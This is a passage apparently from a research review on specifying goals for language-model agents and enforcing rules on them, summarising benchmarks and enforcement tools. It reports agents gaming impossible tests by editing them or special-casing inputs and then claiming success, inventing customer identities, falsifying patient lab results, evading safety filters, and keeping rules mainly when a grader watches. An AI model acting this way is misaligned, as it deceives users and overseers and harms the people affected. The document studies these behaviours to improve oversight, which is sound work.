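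In *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026), models wrote structured English instead of temporal logic. Each phrase has a fixed meaning, and ordinary software converts the result into a formula. In one such language, "whenever migrating, immediately up" requires the site to be up at every moment of the migration, while "upon migrating, immediately up" requires this only when the migration begins, so the site could go down a second later. A person can learn this difference without learning any symbols, but can also easily overlook it.

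The method was tested on 218 real requirements, including some for a medical ventilator and an aircraft autopilot. Experts listed the plausible meanings of many of these requirements, and found 64 for one ventilator requirement. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.57 times as high when it wrote structured English as it did with the best alternative method, and GPT-4.1 scored 1.43 times as high. The scoring was generous, since a model succeeded if any of its ten attempts matched any plausible meaning.

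### Examples, questions and translation back into English

Mendoza and colleagues also use examples to choose between candidate formulas. Their software finds a history that some candidates accept and others reject, and the person judges whether it is acceptable. For the two site formulas, this could be a history in which the agent leaves the site up and never migrates. If the person rejects that history, the software eliminates □(migrating → up), which accepts it.

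The software looks for examples that split the remaining candidates roughly in half. Narrowing nine candidates to one can then take as few as three or four examples, and narrowing 1,000 to one about ten. In the tests, no requirement needed more than 11 examples. An earlier method needed up to 93, and on average 1.74 times as many as the software.

This task should suit people better than the one Hurley and colleagues set, because the person compares an example with their own wishes instead of working out what a formula permits. But Mendoza and colleagues simulated the users, who always answered in line with an expert's specification. A real user could eliminate the right formula with one wrong answer.

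The method also depends on having a good candidate to choose. For 14% of the requirements, the model produced no plausible formula in up to 1,000 attempts, so the researchers added expert-written ones before testing the examples. In the site case, both formulas allow the agent to shut the site down after the migration, so no example that distinguishes between them would reveal that problem.

*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that shows behaviours that satisfy a formula so that the writer can spot differences from what they meant. The researchers used it to revise their own formulas for dangerous driving situations, and found it useful even though they already knew logic. The paper reports only their experience, so it doesn't estimate how many errors the tool prevents.

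Back-translation turns the formula into English so that the person can check it. Siu and colleagues tested a version of this by showing participants some specifications as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so the symbols were not their only difficulty. The English was a literal translation, and a summary that pointed out surprising consequences might work better.

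Some tools ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Dantas and colleagues name two, NL2Spec and ClarifySTL, and conclude that such dialogues reduce errors of meaning but don't eliminate them, particularly when requirements are new or ambiguous. A question can help only if the software detects the ambiguity. In the site example, the software would have to detect that "while you migrate" doesn't specify what should happen before or after the migration.

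### Whether step lists would do better

Neither Siu and colleagues nor Hurley and colleagues gave participants the same task as a list of steps, so their results do not show that goals are harder to check than instructions. A list of steps probably would have been easier to check in their games, because the opponents did not move. A participant could have followed one route across the grid instead of considering every route the specification allowed.

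That advantage shrinks when the world is less predictable. A step list for the migration might be to copy the database, connect the site to the copy and delete the original. The list has no "until" or "always" to misunderstand, but orders that customers place during the copying may exist only in the original, which the last step deletes. The reader has to foresee this because the list doesn't mention orders. The list also has a grounding problem if the company has two databases, because "the database" could refer to either one.

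The evidence on language models doesn't settle the question either. Zuo and colleagues cite an earlier finding that GPT-4 was only 35% accurate when it wrote plans for simple problems directly. That figure isn't directly comparable to GPT-4o's 24.8%, because it measures whether a plan works rather than whether a translated problem matches the request, and the models and tasks also differ. To compare steps and goals directly, researchers could give the same requests to two groups and have one write steps and the other write goals. They could then run both versions in a simulator that sometimes introduces faults, and count how often each result was what the person wanted.

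## Experiments comparing instructions, declared goals and enforced constraints

A correct specification helps only if the agent acts on it, and researchers have tested whether agents built on language models do. These agents act through *tool calls*, which are requests to run a function such as looking up an order or changing a booking. Some experiments changed only the text the model reads. Others gave the agent an explicit structure, such as a graph of goals or a plan. The rest added *enforcement*, in which software outside the model checks actions and can block them.

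Many of these experiments use τ-bench or an extension of it. τ-bench is a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, in which a second language model plays the customer. The agent completes a task if the final state of the database matches a target. The benchmark's rules are mostly action constraints, such as a requirement to confirm the customer's identity before doing anything else.

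### Procedure as text and as code

Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, compared three agents at Singapore Management University. The agents handled 97 banking tasks from an extension of τ-bench and had the same models and tools available:

- The *baseline* agent had the bank's policy in its prompt and decided everything else itself.
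- The *skill-file* agent also had three text files on banking procedures, dealing with customers and searching the bank's documents.
- The *state machine* was ordinary code that moved the conversation through phases, from greeting to confirmation. In each phase it offered the model only some of the tools.

The researchers ran every task once with each agent on five models. They did this twice, first supplying exactly the documents each task needed and then making the agent search for them. The informative tasks are those that one agent completed and the other did not:

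| Agent compared with the baseline | Only this agent succeeded | Only the baseline succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Skill files, documents supplied | 36 | 49 |
| Skill files, agent searches | 37 | 22 |
| State machine, documents supplied | 22 | 95 |
| State machine, agent searches | 24 | 37 |

Overall, the state machine won 46 tasks and lost 132. The skill files won 73 and lost 71, so on average they made no difference, but they did significantly better when the agent had to search than when it had the right documents. Lim and colleagues conclude that the files substitute for information the agent lacks and add little when it already has that information.

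The skill files also made individual changes to the database more accurate in all ten combinations of model and search method. This did not raise overall success because a typical task required eight changes, and one mistake was enough to fail it.

The skill files, which the paper calls "declarative", describe procedure rather than goals for the state of the world. They specify, for example, when to verify a customer, which tool an operation needs and which request to handle first. Some entries mention the state of the world, but only as a precondition for an action, such as a rule that a credit-limit increase requires no pending disputes. The study therefore compares procedure written as text with procedure written as code, and its finding of no average benefit is not evidence against state goals.

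*A Declarative Language for Building And Orchestrating LLM-Powered Agent Workflows* (Daunis, 2025) also uses "declarative" for a language whose programs consist of loops, branches and tool calls. The language is used at PayPal, where the main reported benefits are 60% less development time and three times faster deployment. These benefits to developers do not show whether the agents did what people wanted.

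### Graphs of goals in Minecraft

An experiment in the game Minecraft came closer to declaring goals. A player who wants a diamond axe needs diamonds, which require an iron pickaxe, which requires iron ore and a furnace. Leung, Wang and Shen (2025), in *From Entity-Centric to Goal-Oriented Graphs*, used a language model to extract a graph of goals from 514 wiki pages and 859 recipes, with each goal linked to those that must be met first. For each task, software followed the links, added up the tools and materials needed, and put the goals and totals into the agent's prompt.

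This resembles elaboration in the JPL planner because software works out the supporting goals. But the goals have no start or end times, and nothing forces the agent to follow the graph.

The researchers ran 66 tasks 30 times each with two models. These are the success rates for one of them, Llama 3.2 Vision, on four groups of tasks:

| Extra information in the prompt | Wood | Iron | Gold | Diamond |
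|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 19.8% | 7.5% | 0% |
| Facts from the wiki and recipes, stored as relations between things | 80.0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Graph built from recipes only, with a materials list | 93.7% | 54.4% | 5.6% | 0% |
| Goal graph from the wiki and recipes, with a materials list | 95.7% | 74.0% | 72.3% | 66.1% |

The last two rows have a similar form but different content. Recipes list an item's ingredients, but not the tool needed to mine a raw material. An agent that does not know it needs an iron pickaxe will fail to mine diamonds, however well its goals are organised. The second row shows that content is not enough either, since that agent's information came from the same sources as the goal graph.

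A further test suggests that the materials list mattered more than the graph itself. The researchers asked models for written plans and checked whether each was workable. Llama's plans were workable in 32% of cases with neither the list nor the goals, 14% with the goals alone, 95% with the list alone and 100% with both. With Gemma 3, adding the goals to the list lowered the share from 95% to 83%. The benefit apparently came from having software do the arithmetic. However, the test favours the list because the researchers used the same graph to produce the list and to score the plans, a problem that does not affect the success rates in the game.

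*Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (Leung, Shen and Ye, 2026) describes a stricter design in which software rejects any action whose prerequisites are not met, but it presents no new experiment. The paper notes that the model that extracts the prerequisite graph is the same model that makes mistakes about order, so it recommends treating the graph as a hypothesis to check.

### Whether agents follow their own plans

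Reviewing an agent's step list beforehand is useful only if the agent then follows it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, using three models on four benchmarks that covered websites, software repairs and simulated household tasks. In one condition, the model wrote a plan and then worked in an ordinary loop, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. The plan stayed in its prompt, but nothing enforced it.

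The researchers counted a plan as kept if the agent carried out its steps in the declared order, with any number of extra actions in between. Agents kept between 12% and 45% of their plans on three of the benchmarks, depending on the model and benchmark, and between 42% and 68% on the fourth, WebArena. Agents kept longer plans less often. On Mind2Web, a benchmark of website tasks, DeepSeek-V4 kept 73% of its plans with fewer than four steps but only 6% of those with more than ten.

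Abandoning a plan can be sensible. A household agent that plans to search three cupboards for a mug should stop if it finds the mug in the first, but this measure could count that as a broken plan. The result still weakens the case for reviewing step lists, because a person who approves a ten-step plan has little assurance that the agent will carry it out.

In another condition, the model chose one of four kinds of planning, and ordinary code then ran the task that way. One kind carried out a fixed plan, and another revised the remaining steps after each result. Success rose from 48% to 92% on the household benchmark and from 36% to 44% on the software repairs. Some of the household gain may come from extra attempts, because the kind of planning that worked best there carries out several candidate plans separately and picks the most promising result. This is impossible when actions are irreversible.

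Explicit structure helped when code carried it out, but the models could not reliably tell which of the four kinds a task needed. On every combination of model and benchmark, using the best single kind for all tasks beat letting the model choose.

### Moving the check to the action

In the Singapore study, the bank's most important rule is that the agent must verify a customer's identity before making a *write*, a tool call that changes the database. With documents supplied, the baseline agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 broke this rule in 41.7% of tasks. Skill files cut the rate to 15.6%, and the state machine to 11.7%. But the share of tasks completed also fell, from 25.0% to 15.6% with skill files and 5.3% with the state machine. In most other settings, the baseline rarely broke the rule, and neither addition made a significant difference.

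The state machine was designed to make such violations impossible, but its code checked that the customer was verified on entry to the phase for making changes, rather than at each change. If the code misjudged which phase the conversation was in, the model could make a change without passing the check. A spacecraft that acts on a wrong estimate of its own state has the same weakness.

Lim and colleagues then removed the phases and put the check on the write tools themselves. Any write before a successful identity check went back to the model with a request to verify the customer. They tested this on one model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, with the documents supplied:

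| Agent | Tasks with an unauthorized write | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.009 |
| State machine | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.016 |
| Check on the write tools | 0% | 49.0% | $0.022 |

None of the 467 writes in the last row was unauthorized, because the software blocks every unauthorized write by design. The number of completed tasks is more informative, and blocking did not reduce it. However, this model had broken the rule in only about four tasks to begin with, so the software seldom had to block a write. A test on Haiku 4.5, which broke the rule far more often, would show more about the effects of repeated blocking.

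The rate of violations also depends on the simulated customer. The baseline agent using Qwen3.5-Flash made unauthorized writes in 32.0% of tasks when a weaker model played the customer, compared with 10.4% when a stronger model did. Lim and colleagues explain that the weaker simulator did less to prompt the identity check, so the agent more often made a write without one. Rates of unauthorized writes therefore cannot be compared between studies that use different simulated customers.

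### How Agent-C uses a solver

A check that one event precedes another needs only a few lines of code. Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C for longer sets of rules about the order of tool calls and the data in them. It works like this:

1. Agent-C keeps a record of every tool call so far, with its inputs, its output and relevant facts from the database.
2. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds the call to the record and translates the record and the rules into a logical formula.
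3. A *solver*, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, looks for some way to continue the record that obeys every rule.
4. If none exists, Agent-C blocks the call before it runs and has the model produce another.

Suppose a customer asks about an order before giving any identification, and a rule requires a successful identity check that matches the order's owner before the lookup. A later check would not satisfy the rule, so the solver finds no valid continuation and Agent-C blocks the lookup. If another rule requires a receipt after every refund, Agent-C allows the refund because the agent can still send the receipt, but the agent cannot end the task normally until it does.

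This is a feasibility check like those on goal networks, but it covers the order of events, not clock times. It also assumes the agent will be able to make whatever calls are still needed. For example, the solver has no information about whether the email server that sends receipts is working.

The rules can refer to the state of the world. One rule allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card, and Agent-C looks up the original method in the shop's database. This rule is still an action constraint, because it restricts only what the agent may do when it issues a refund.

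Kamath and colleagues measured *conformance*, the share of runs that followed the rules, and *utility*, the share that followed the rules and also completed the task:

| Model and setting | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with it | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
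| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The perfect conformance is again by design. The agents never broke the rules as the researchers had written them, but those rules may not have covered everything the shop or airline would want.

The gains in utility are harder to interpret. A run that completes the task but breaks a rule scores zero for utility, so some of the gain may come from runs that would have completed the task anyway but now follow the rules. The airline results also show that blocking bad actions can do little by itself to raise utility. Claude broke a rule in 30% of runs without Agent-C and in none with it, but utility rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which is about the margin of error. Most of the runs that had broken a rule evidently followed the rules with Agent-C but failed the task.

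Enforcement made more difference when the simulated customer tried to get the agent to break the rules. In 17 such tasks at the shop, Claude without Agent-C followed the rules in 23.5% of runs and did what the customer wanted in 29.4%. With Agent-C, it followed the rules in every run and never did what the customer wanted. Both models date from 2025, so the figures without enforcement may not apply to current models.

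Results also depend on how the software responds after blocking a call. With Qwen3-8B, a small model, Agent-C can go back and change only the offending part of a call while the model is still generating it. This gave a utility of 42.1% at the shop, compared with 36.5% when Agent-C prompted the model to try again. Only the second method works with models such as Claude and GPT-5, because their developers do not expose the probabilities that the first method needs. The checks also take time. With a larger Qwen model, ordinary tasks took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without restrictions.

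### The verifier tax

Enforcement can also rely on a language model to judge each action. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 2,970 runs of τ-bench with two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The same model planned, acted and verified the actions. When the verifier rejected an action, the model could revise it, but after three rejections in one turn the software let the action through.

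They separated tasks completed safely from tasks completed with at least one broken rule. The table compares the agent without a verifier to the agent whose verifier had the full policy:

| Model and setting | Safe completions, no verifier | Safe completions, verifier | Unsafe completions, no verifier | Unsafe completions, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
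| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

The study found that a verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and successfully in most settings. Safe completions were at least as rare without a verifier, so the low rate is not evidence that blocking made the agents fail. The "tax" in the title refers to longer conversations and extra computing, since agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) as agents without one.

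The 94% figure comes from one setting, GPT-OSS-20B at the shop, and does not fit well with the rest of the data. A separate audit found that 93.7% of all runs in that setting contained an identifier the model had invented, such as a false customer name. Verifiers made roughly 2,500 rejections across the study. Even if all of these came from this setting and accounted for 94% of its violations, the verifier would have missed only about 160. But at least 620 of the setting's 690 runs with a verifier contained an invented identifier, so the 94% cannot include most of these cases.

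In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal details. The agent invented the name "John Doe" and the postcode 12345 and looked them up. The system accepted them, and the agent completed the task. A language model reading the conversation can easily miss invented details like these. Sah and colleagues recommend using ordinary code to check that every identifier came from an earlier tool result.

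They attribute the poor results mainly to agents that could not find a permitted alternative after a rejection. The models' general weakness seems at least as important, since success rates were 21.3% in runs with no rejections or tool errors and 18.7% in runs with rejections but no tool errors.

Exact checks can help an agent complete a task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) used short pieces of code to check each tool call against the database before it ran. Both safety and task success improved, because the checks stopped wrong changes that the agent could not have undone. By contrast, Kamath and colleagues found that DynaGuard, which uses a language model as judge, lowered the shop utility of their largest Qwen model from 25.5% to 9.6%. The same model reached 53.3% with Agent-C. These comparisons favour exact checks, at least for rules that someone can write exactly.

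### Letting a model write the rules

A person has to write the rules for Agent-C or ask a model to translate them from English. *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) instead used a second model, the critic, to propose new rules after analyzing complete runs. Most took the form "whenever this condition holds, do not take that action next". One stopped the agent from making a wooden pickaxe when it already had one. Ordinary software then checked every proposed action against the rules.

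On 100 simulated household tasks, LogicGuard raised the completion rate by 25% compared with the same kind of agent without it. It also made an agent that mined diamonds in Minecraft safer and more efficient. Many of the rules came from error messages, such as the error for trying to mine diamonds without an iron pickaxe, so part of the benefit may come from information about how the world works, as with the skill files and the goal graphs.

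These rules are weaker than Agent-C's in one respect. The software removes a rule if the agent runs into it too many times. This is reasonable for a rule meant to save effort, because the critic may have been wrong. But it would be dangerous for a rule that protects a customer's account, because an agent could get past the rule by persisting.

### How reviewers grade the evidence

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing what language-model agents do. They rated the certainty of the evidence for their nine main conclusions using GRADE, a system from medical research. Seven of the nine received the lowest grade, "Very Low", which means that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in a narrow field.

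The reviewers call the verifier tax the most consequential empirical finding in the studies they reviewed, but note that nobody has replicated it. They attribute it to agents finding other unsafe routes after being blocked. The original data support this explanation only in part, since agents without a verifier took unsafe routes about as often.

Checking actions at runtime has been described as the most mature form of enforcement. In one study of household agents, it cut unsafe actions by 65%, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short sequences. For example, an agent could follow every rule about individual bookings and still book a traveller into two hotels for the same night.

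Their systematic search ended in May 2026, so the grades do not cover the later studies by Lim et al. and Oota et al. Those studies have similar limits. For instance, there is only one test of the check on the write tools, and it used one model in one simulated bank.

### The missing trial

None of these experiments gave the same agent the same task both as a list of steps and as goal states with time limits. The Singapore study compared ways of delivering a procedure, the Minecraft goals had no time limits, and the enforcement studies mostly restricted actions. So they cannot show whether declaring states reduces specification gaming or side effects.

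A direct comparison could use the database migration from the previous section. One group of agents would receive steps: copy the database, connect the site to the copy, check that recent orders appear, and delete the original. Another would receive state goals: the site responds to customers from now until a day after the switch, the database it uses contains every order throughout that time, and the switch happens by Sunday.

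Both versions would have to contain the same facts. If only the goals mentioned customers' orders, the agent might do better with them only because it had been told about orders, much as the skill files helped mainly when documents were missing. Several people should write each version, so that the result does not depend on one writer's skill.

The researchers would also run each version with and without enforcement, so that they don't mistake a benefit of enforcement for a benefit of goals. To enforce the steps, software would block any action not on the list. To enforce the goals, it would block any action that a model of the system predicts would violate one of them.

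Some runs should include a fault, such as a disk that fills up halfway through copying. Others should give the agent an impossible task, to test whether it reports this or claims success.

People who know what the company wanted should judge a complete record of what changed, without knowing which version of the request the agent received. The scoring should not rely on either version, because an agent that kept every stated condition but deleted the company's backups to make room would get full marks on the goals.

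Such a trial would need many more tasks than the Singapore study's 97. Suppose the two versions lead to different outcomes in a fifth of tasks, and the goals do better in 60% of those, an overall advantage of four percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that advantage by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 1,000 tasks, of which about 200 would have different outcomes.

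## Experiments on whether agents break or game stated constraints

Researchers have tested agents in situations where breaking or gaming a constraint gives them an advantage. In some experiments, the agent cannot meet its goal honestly. In others, a rule gets in the way of the result the user wants, or the user has not mentioned something the agent might damage. In most of these experiments, the researchers stated any constraint only in a prompt and checked afterwards whether the agent had kept it.

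### Tests that no correct program can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests so that they contradicted the written specification. For example, if the specification implies that a function should return 4 when its input is 2, the test in a "one-off" task requires 5. In a "conflicting" task, one test requires 4 and another requires 5. The prompt included instructions to follow the specification, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to modify the tests. An agent that passed every test had cheated, so the pass rate directly measures specification gaming.

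The main instruction is to reach a final state in which the program matches its specification. "Do not modify the tests" is effectively a maintenance goal, though worded as a rule about actions, because snapshots of the test file would show a breach. In the main experiment, nothing enforced either instruction, and agents could edit the test files.

The 2025 models cheated often when the tasks came from large software projects. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting tasks, and o3 on 49%. On short, self-contained problems, GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

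Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used more varied methods. In one case, GPT-5 created a value that counted as equal to any text, so it matched two different expected answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 made a function count its own calls and return a different answer the second time.

These rates are approximate. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which later reused the benchmark, left out 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting tasks from the software projects because the benchmark's own changes had broken the test file, for example by preventing it from compiling. A pass or failure on those tasks shows little about whether an agent would game a working test.

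### Newer models on impossible tasks

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave seven newer models 20 small tasks of the same kind. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, the specification for a palindrome checker said to ignore case and punctuation, but one test passed only if the program rejected "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The constraints were again only instructions in the prompt, which told the agent to follow the specification and not to modify the test file. The prompt also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed.

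| Model | Runs with cheating (of 120) | Share of those in which the agent clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% |

The agents rarely cheated by mistake. In 97% of the runs with cheating, they recognised in their reasoning that the test contradicted the specification. In one task, a test required the factorial of 5 to be 100 instead of 120. Gemini set out to return 100 for that input and then reported that all tests passed. The report was literally true, so "all tests pass" is weak evidence that an agent has done what the user wanted.

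A model's answers about cheating are also weak evidence of whether it will cheat. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 never chose the shortcut in 200 written dilemmas about work tasks, but both cheated in most of the coding runs.

These figures may already be out of date for some developers' models. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a December report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

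### How much wording helps

Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the conflicting versions of the short problems. GPT-5 cheated on up to 92% of them with the looser prompts, but on only 1% when instructed to stop and explain any flawed test. The same change cut o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. On the large software projects, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

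Ozer and Nti later added a short passage to their prompt. In it, they gave the specification priority over any test that contradicted it, told the agent to leave such a test failing, and described reporting the conflict as an acceptable outcome. With this passage, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs. Without it, the five models that cheated had done so in 88% of comparable runs.

The addition combined a priority, a prohibition and permission to leave a test failing, so the result does not show which of the three mattered. It also described the exact kind of conflict the researchers had planted. People writing real requests can rarely foresee a conflict that precisely, and if they could, they would probably fix the test instead.

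Other wording makes cheating more likely. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and a rule against cheating on it. Working alone, 7% of agents using a smaller GPT-5.6 model broke the rule. When agents were also told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 broke it, compared with 4 of 68 in a similar test where they weren't told this. Ozer and Nti's prompt also combined a rule with much the same statement, which may explain some of their high rates.

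A general instruction not to cheat has had mixed results. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports tests on impossible tasks in programs with a graphical interface. The instruction cut that model's cheating rate from 13.3% to 3.8%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated more with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%), though this increase could be due to chance.

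### A way out, and a check beforehand

Zhong and colleagues also let agents abandon an impossible task by submitting a short code that asked for human intervention and ended the run. On the conflicting tasks from large projects, this option cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less. On ordinary tasks, it slightly lowered the share that agents solved.

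A feasibility check like the one in a goal network could detect some of these conflicts before the agent starts. In a conflicting task, one test accepts only 4 and the other only 5. No value satisfies both, so the merge fails, as it did for 10–20 °C and 0–5 °C. One-off tasks are harder because the tests are consistent with each other and contradict only the English specification. Someone would first have to translate that specification into a formal one, which can introduce errors.

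Even the easy case depends on the checker's model. A function that counts its calls can return 4 the first time and 5 the second, so the two tests conflict only if the checker's model requires a function to always give the same output for the same input. Without that requirement, the checker would report that the task is feasible, and the solution it found would be the cheat.

The agents studied by Ozer and Nti had usually detected the contradiction themselves, so an outside check would help less with detection than with what happens next. It could stop the task and show the person which two requirements conflict. An agent that finds the conflict halfway through decides for itself which requirement to drop, and it may not mention this in its report.

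### Locking the tests

Some runs of ImpossibleBench restricted agents' access to the tests. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks because they had less information. Making the tests read-only preserved ordinary performance and stopped agents from editing them, which worked well against cheating by Claude Opus 4.1. An agent could still write a program that treats the tested input as a special case.

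Making the test files read-only would also have done little in the later experiment, because GPT-5.6, Gemini and Kimi changed only their own code, not the tests. The lock constrains one state variable, the contents of the test file, but its purpose concerns another, the program's behaviour. Ozer and Nti suggest also running hidden tests drawn from the specification, which would check more of that behaviour.

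Language models can review the finished work, but they miss many cases of cheating. In the 2025 tests, they detected 86–89% of the cheating on short problems and 42–65% on large projects. One model reviewer accepted a change that contradicted the specification because the agent had described it as "backward compatibility".

Agents that work in teams can also pick up cheating from each other. Vaid let agents see a shared record of their teammates' code. Of those who saw a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Even a rejected cheat shows other agents a method that passes the test, so a system that blocks a breach may also need to hide it from them.

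Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating more. In a test with one cheating teammate, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two warnings. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of Vaid's experiments.

### When a rule blocks the result

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond software tests, with 40 scenarios in which an agent can reach a business target by breaking a legal, ethical or safety rule. The rules are in the prompt that defines the agent's role. Most are action constraints, and the software does not enforce them. Some of the software's checks have deliberate gaps, such as a script that tests whether a safety log exists but not whether it is genuine.

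In one scenario, the agent recruits patients for a clinical trial. The user wants at least 50 patients invited, but the agent may invite only those who meet the medical criteria, including a laboratory result of at most 10.0. The database contains 30 eligible patients and another 25 with a result of 10.5. An agent using Minimax-M2.7 decided without evidence that the 25 results were probably typing errors and replaced them with values between 5.1 and 7.5.

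Each scenario has two versions. In the "mandated" version, the user insists on the outcome, for example by saying that the analysis must show statistical significance. In the "incentivized" version, the user only describes what depends on it, such as a good chance of publication. Neither version tells the agent to break a rule. Four language models judged whether each run contained an intentional violation, and no model judged its own runs. The revised 2026 version of the study covers 12 models, including these six:

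| Model | Violations when the user insisted on the outcome | Violations when the user only described the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 25.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37.5% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.5% | 45.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 45.0% | 27.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.2% | 56.4% |

Agents broke the rules only slightly more often when the user insisted on the outcome (about 34% of runs) than when the user described an incentive (about 29%). These rates come from 473 pairs of runs, across all 12 models, in which the same model completed both versions of a scenario. In 109 pairs the agent broke the rules in both versions, and in 284 it broke them in neither. In 50 pairs it broke them only when the user insisted, and in 30 only when the user described an incentive. Users therefore cannot rely on softer wording to prevent violations.

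The role mattered more in a comparison of two scenarios where the agent had nearly the same job, checking whether experimental data passed a statistical threshold. Agents broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in 4.5% when preparing an application to renew a research grant. This covers only two scenarios, but it suggests that agents that follow the rules in one setting may not follow them in another.

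The clinical trial is also an infeasible goal, since no honest agent can invite 50 eligible patients when only 30 exist. A planner would detect this only if the model protected the laboratory results. Suppose the goal is that 50 patients have a recorded result of at most 10.0 and have received an invitation. If the model allows the agent to edit records, the planner would find a valid plan that falsifies 20 of them. Adding a maintenance goal that the results stay unchanged would make the network infeasible, and the user would learn about the shortage before the agent sent any invitations.

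Violation rates fell between older and newer models in five of the nine product families tested and rose in four, though most of these changes were small enough to be due to chance. GPT's rate rose from 6.3% for version 5.1 to 21.2% for 5.5, and Grok's rose from 40.0% for 4.1 to 62.8% for 4.20.

Rates in ordinary use look very different because most tasks involve no such conflict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that internal monitoring caught occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions and, less often, attempts to get into a service by illegitimate means. These attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task and appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored outputs. The 40 scenarios test how often a model tries to get past a restriction when one blocks its task, which this figure does not measure.

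Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 says that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user's goals, while its internal activity indicated that it recognised these actions as transgressions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) described Opus 5.5 as much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it was given.

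### Training agents to please the grader

One possible reason agents favour the check over the rule is that training rewarded them for passing checks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training.

When a grader (the automated process that scores a model's answers) rewards the same behavior that the developers prefer, researchers can't tell from the model's behavior whether it is optimizing for its score or for what the developers prefer. To separate the two, the researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. They trained a second copy on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leaders prefer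 finishing the task. They then gave both copies a coding task that the copies could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Stage of the training run | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The promise was an explicit but unenforced constraint on the agent's actions. Late in training, whether the model kept the promise depended mostly on what it believed the grader would reward. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend on average across 14 coding evaluations, although its strength varied by evaluation.

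The result comes from one training run of a 2025 model that OpenAI had not yet given safety training, so the percentages do not describe any released product. But it suggests a limit to declaring goals in a prompt, since an agent trained this way may obey a stated constraint mainly when it expects someone to check.

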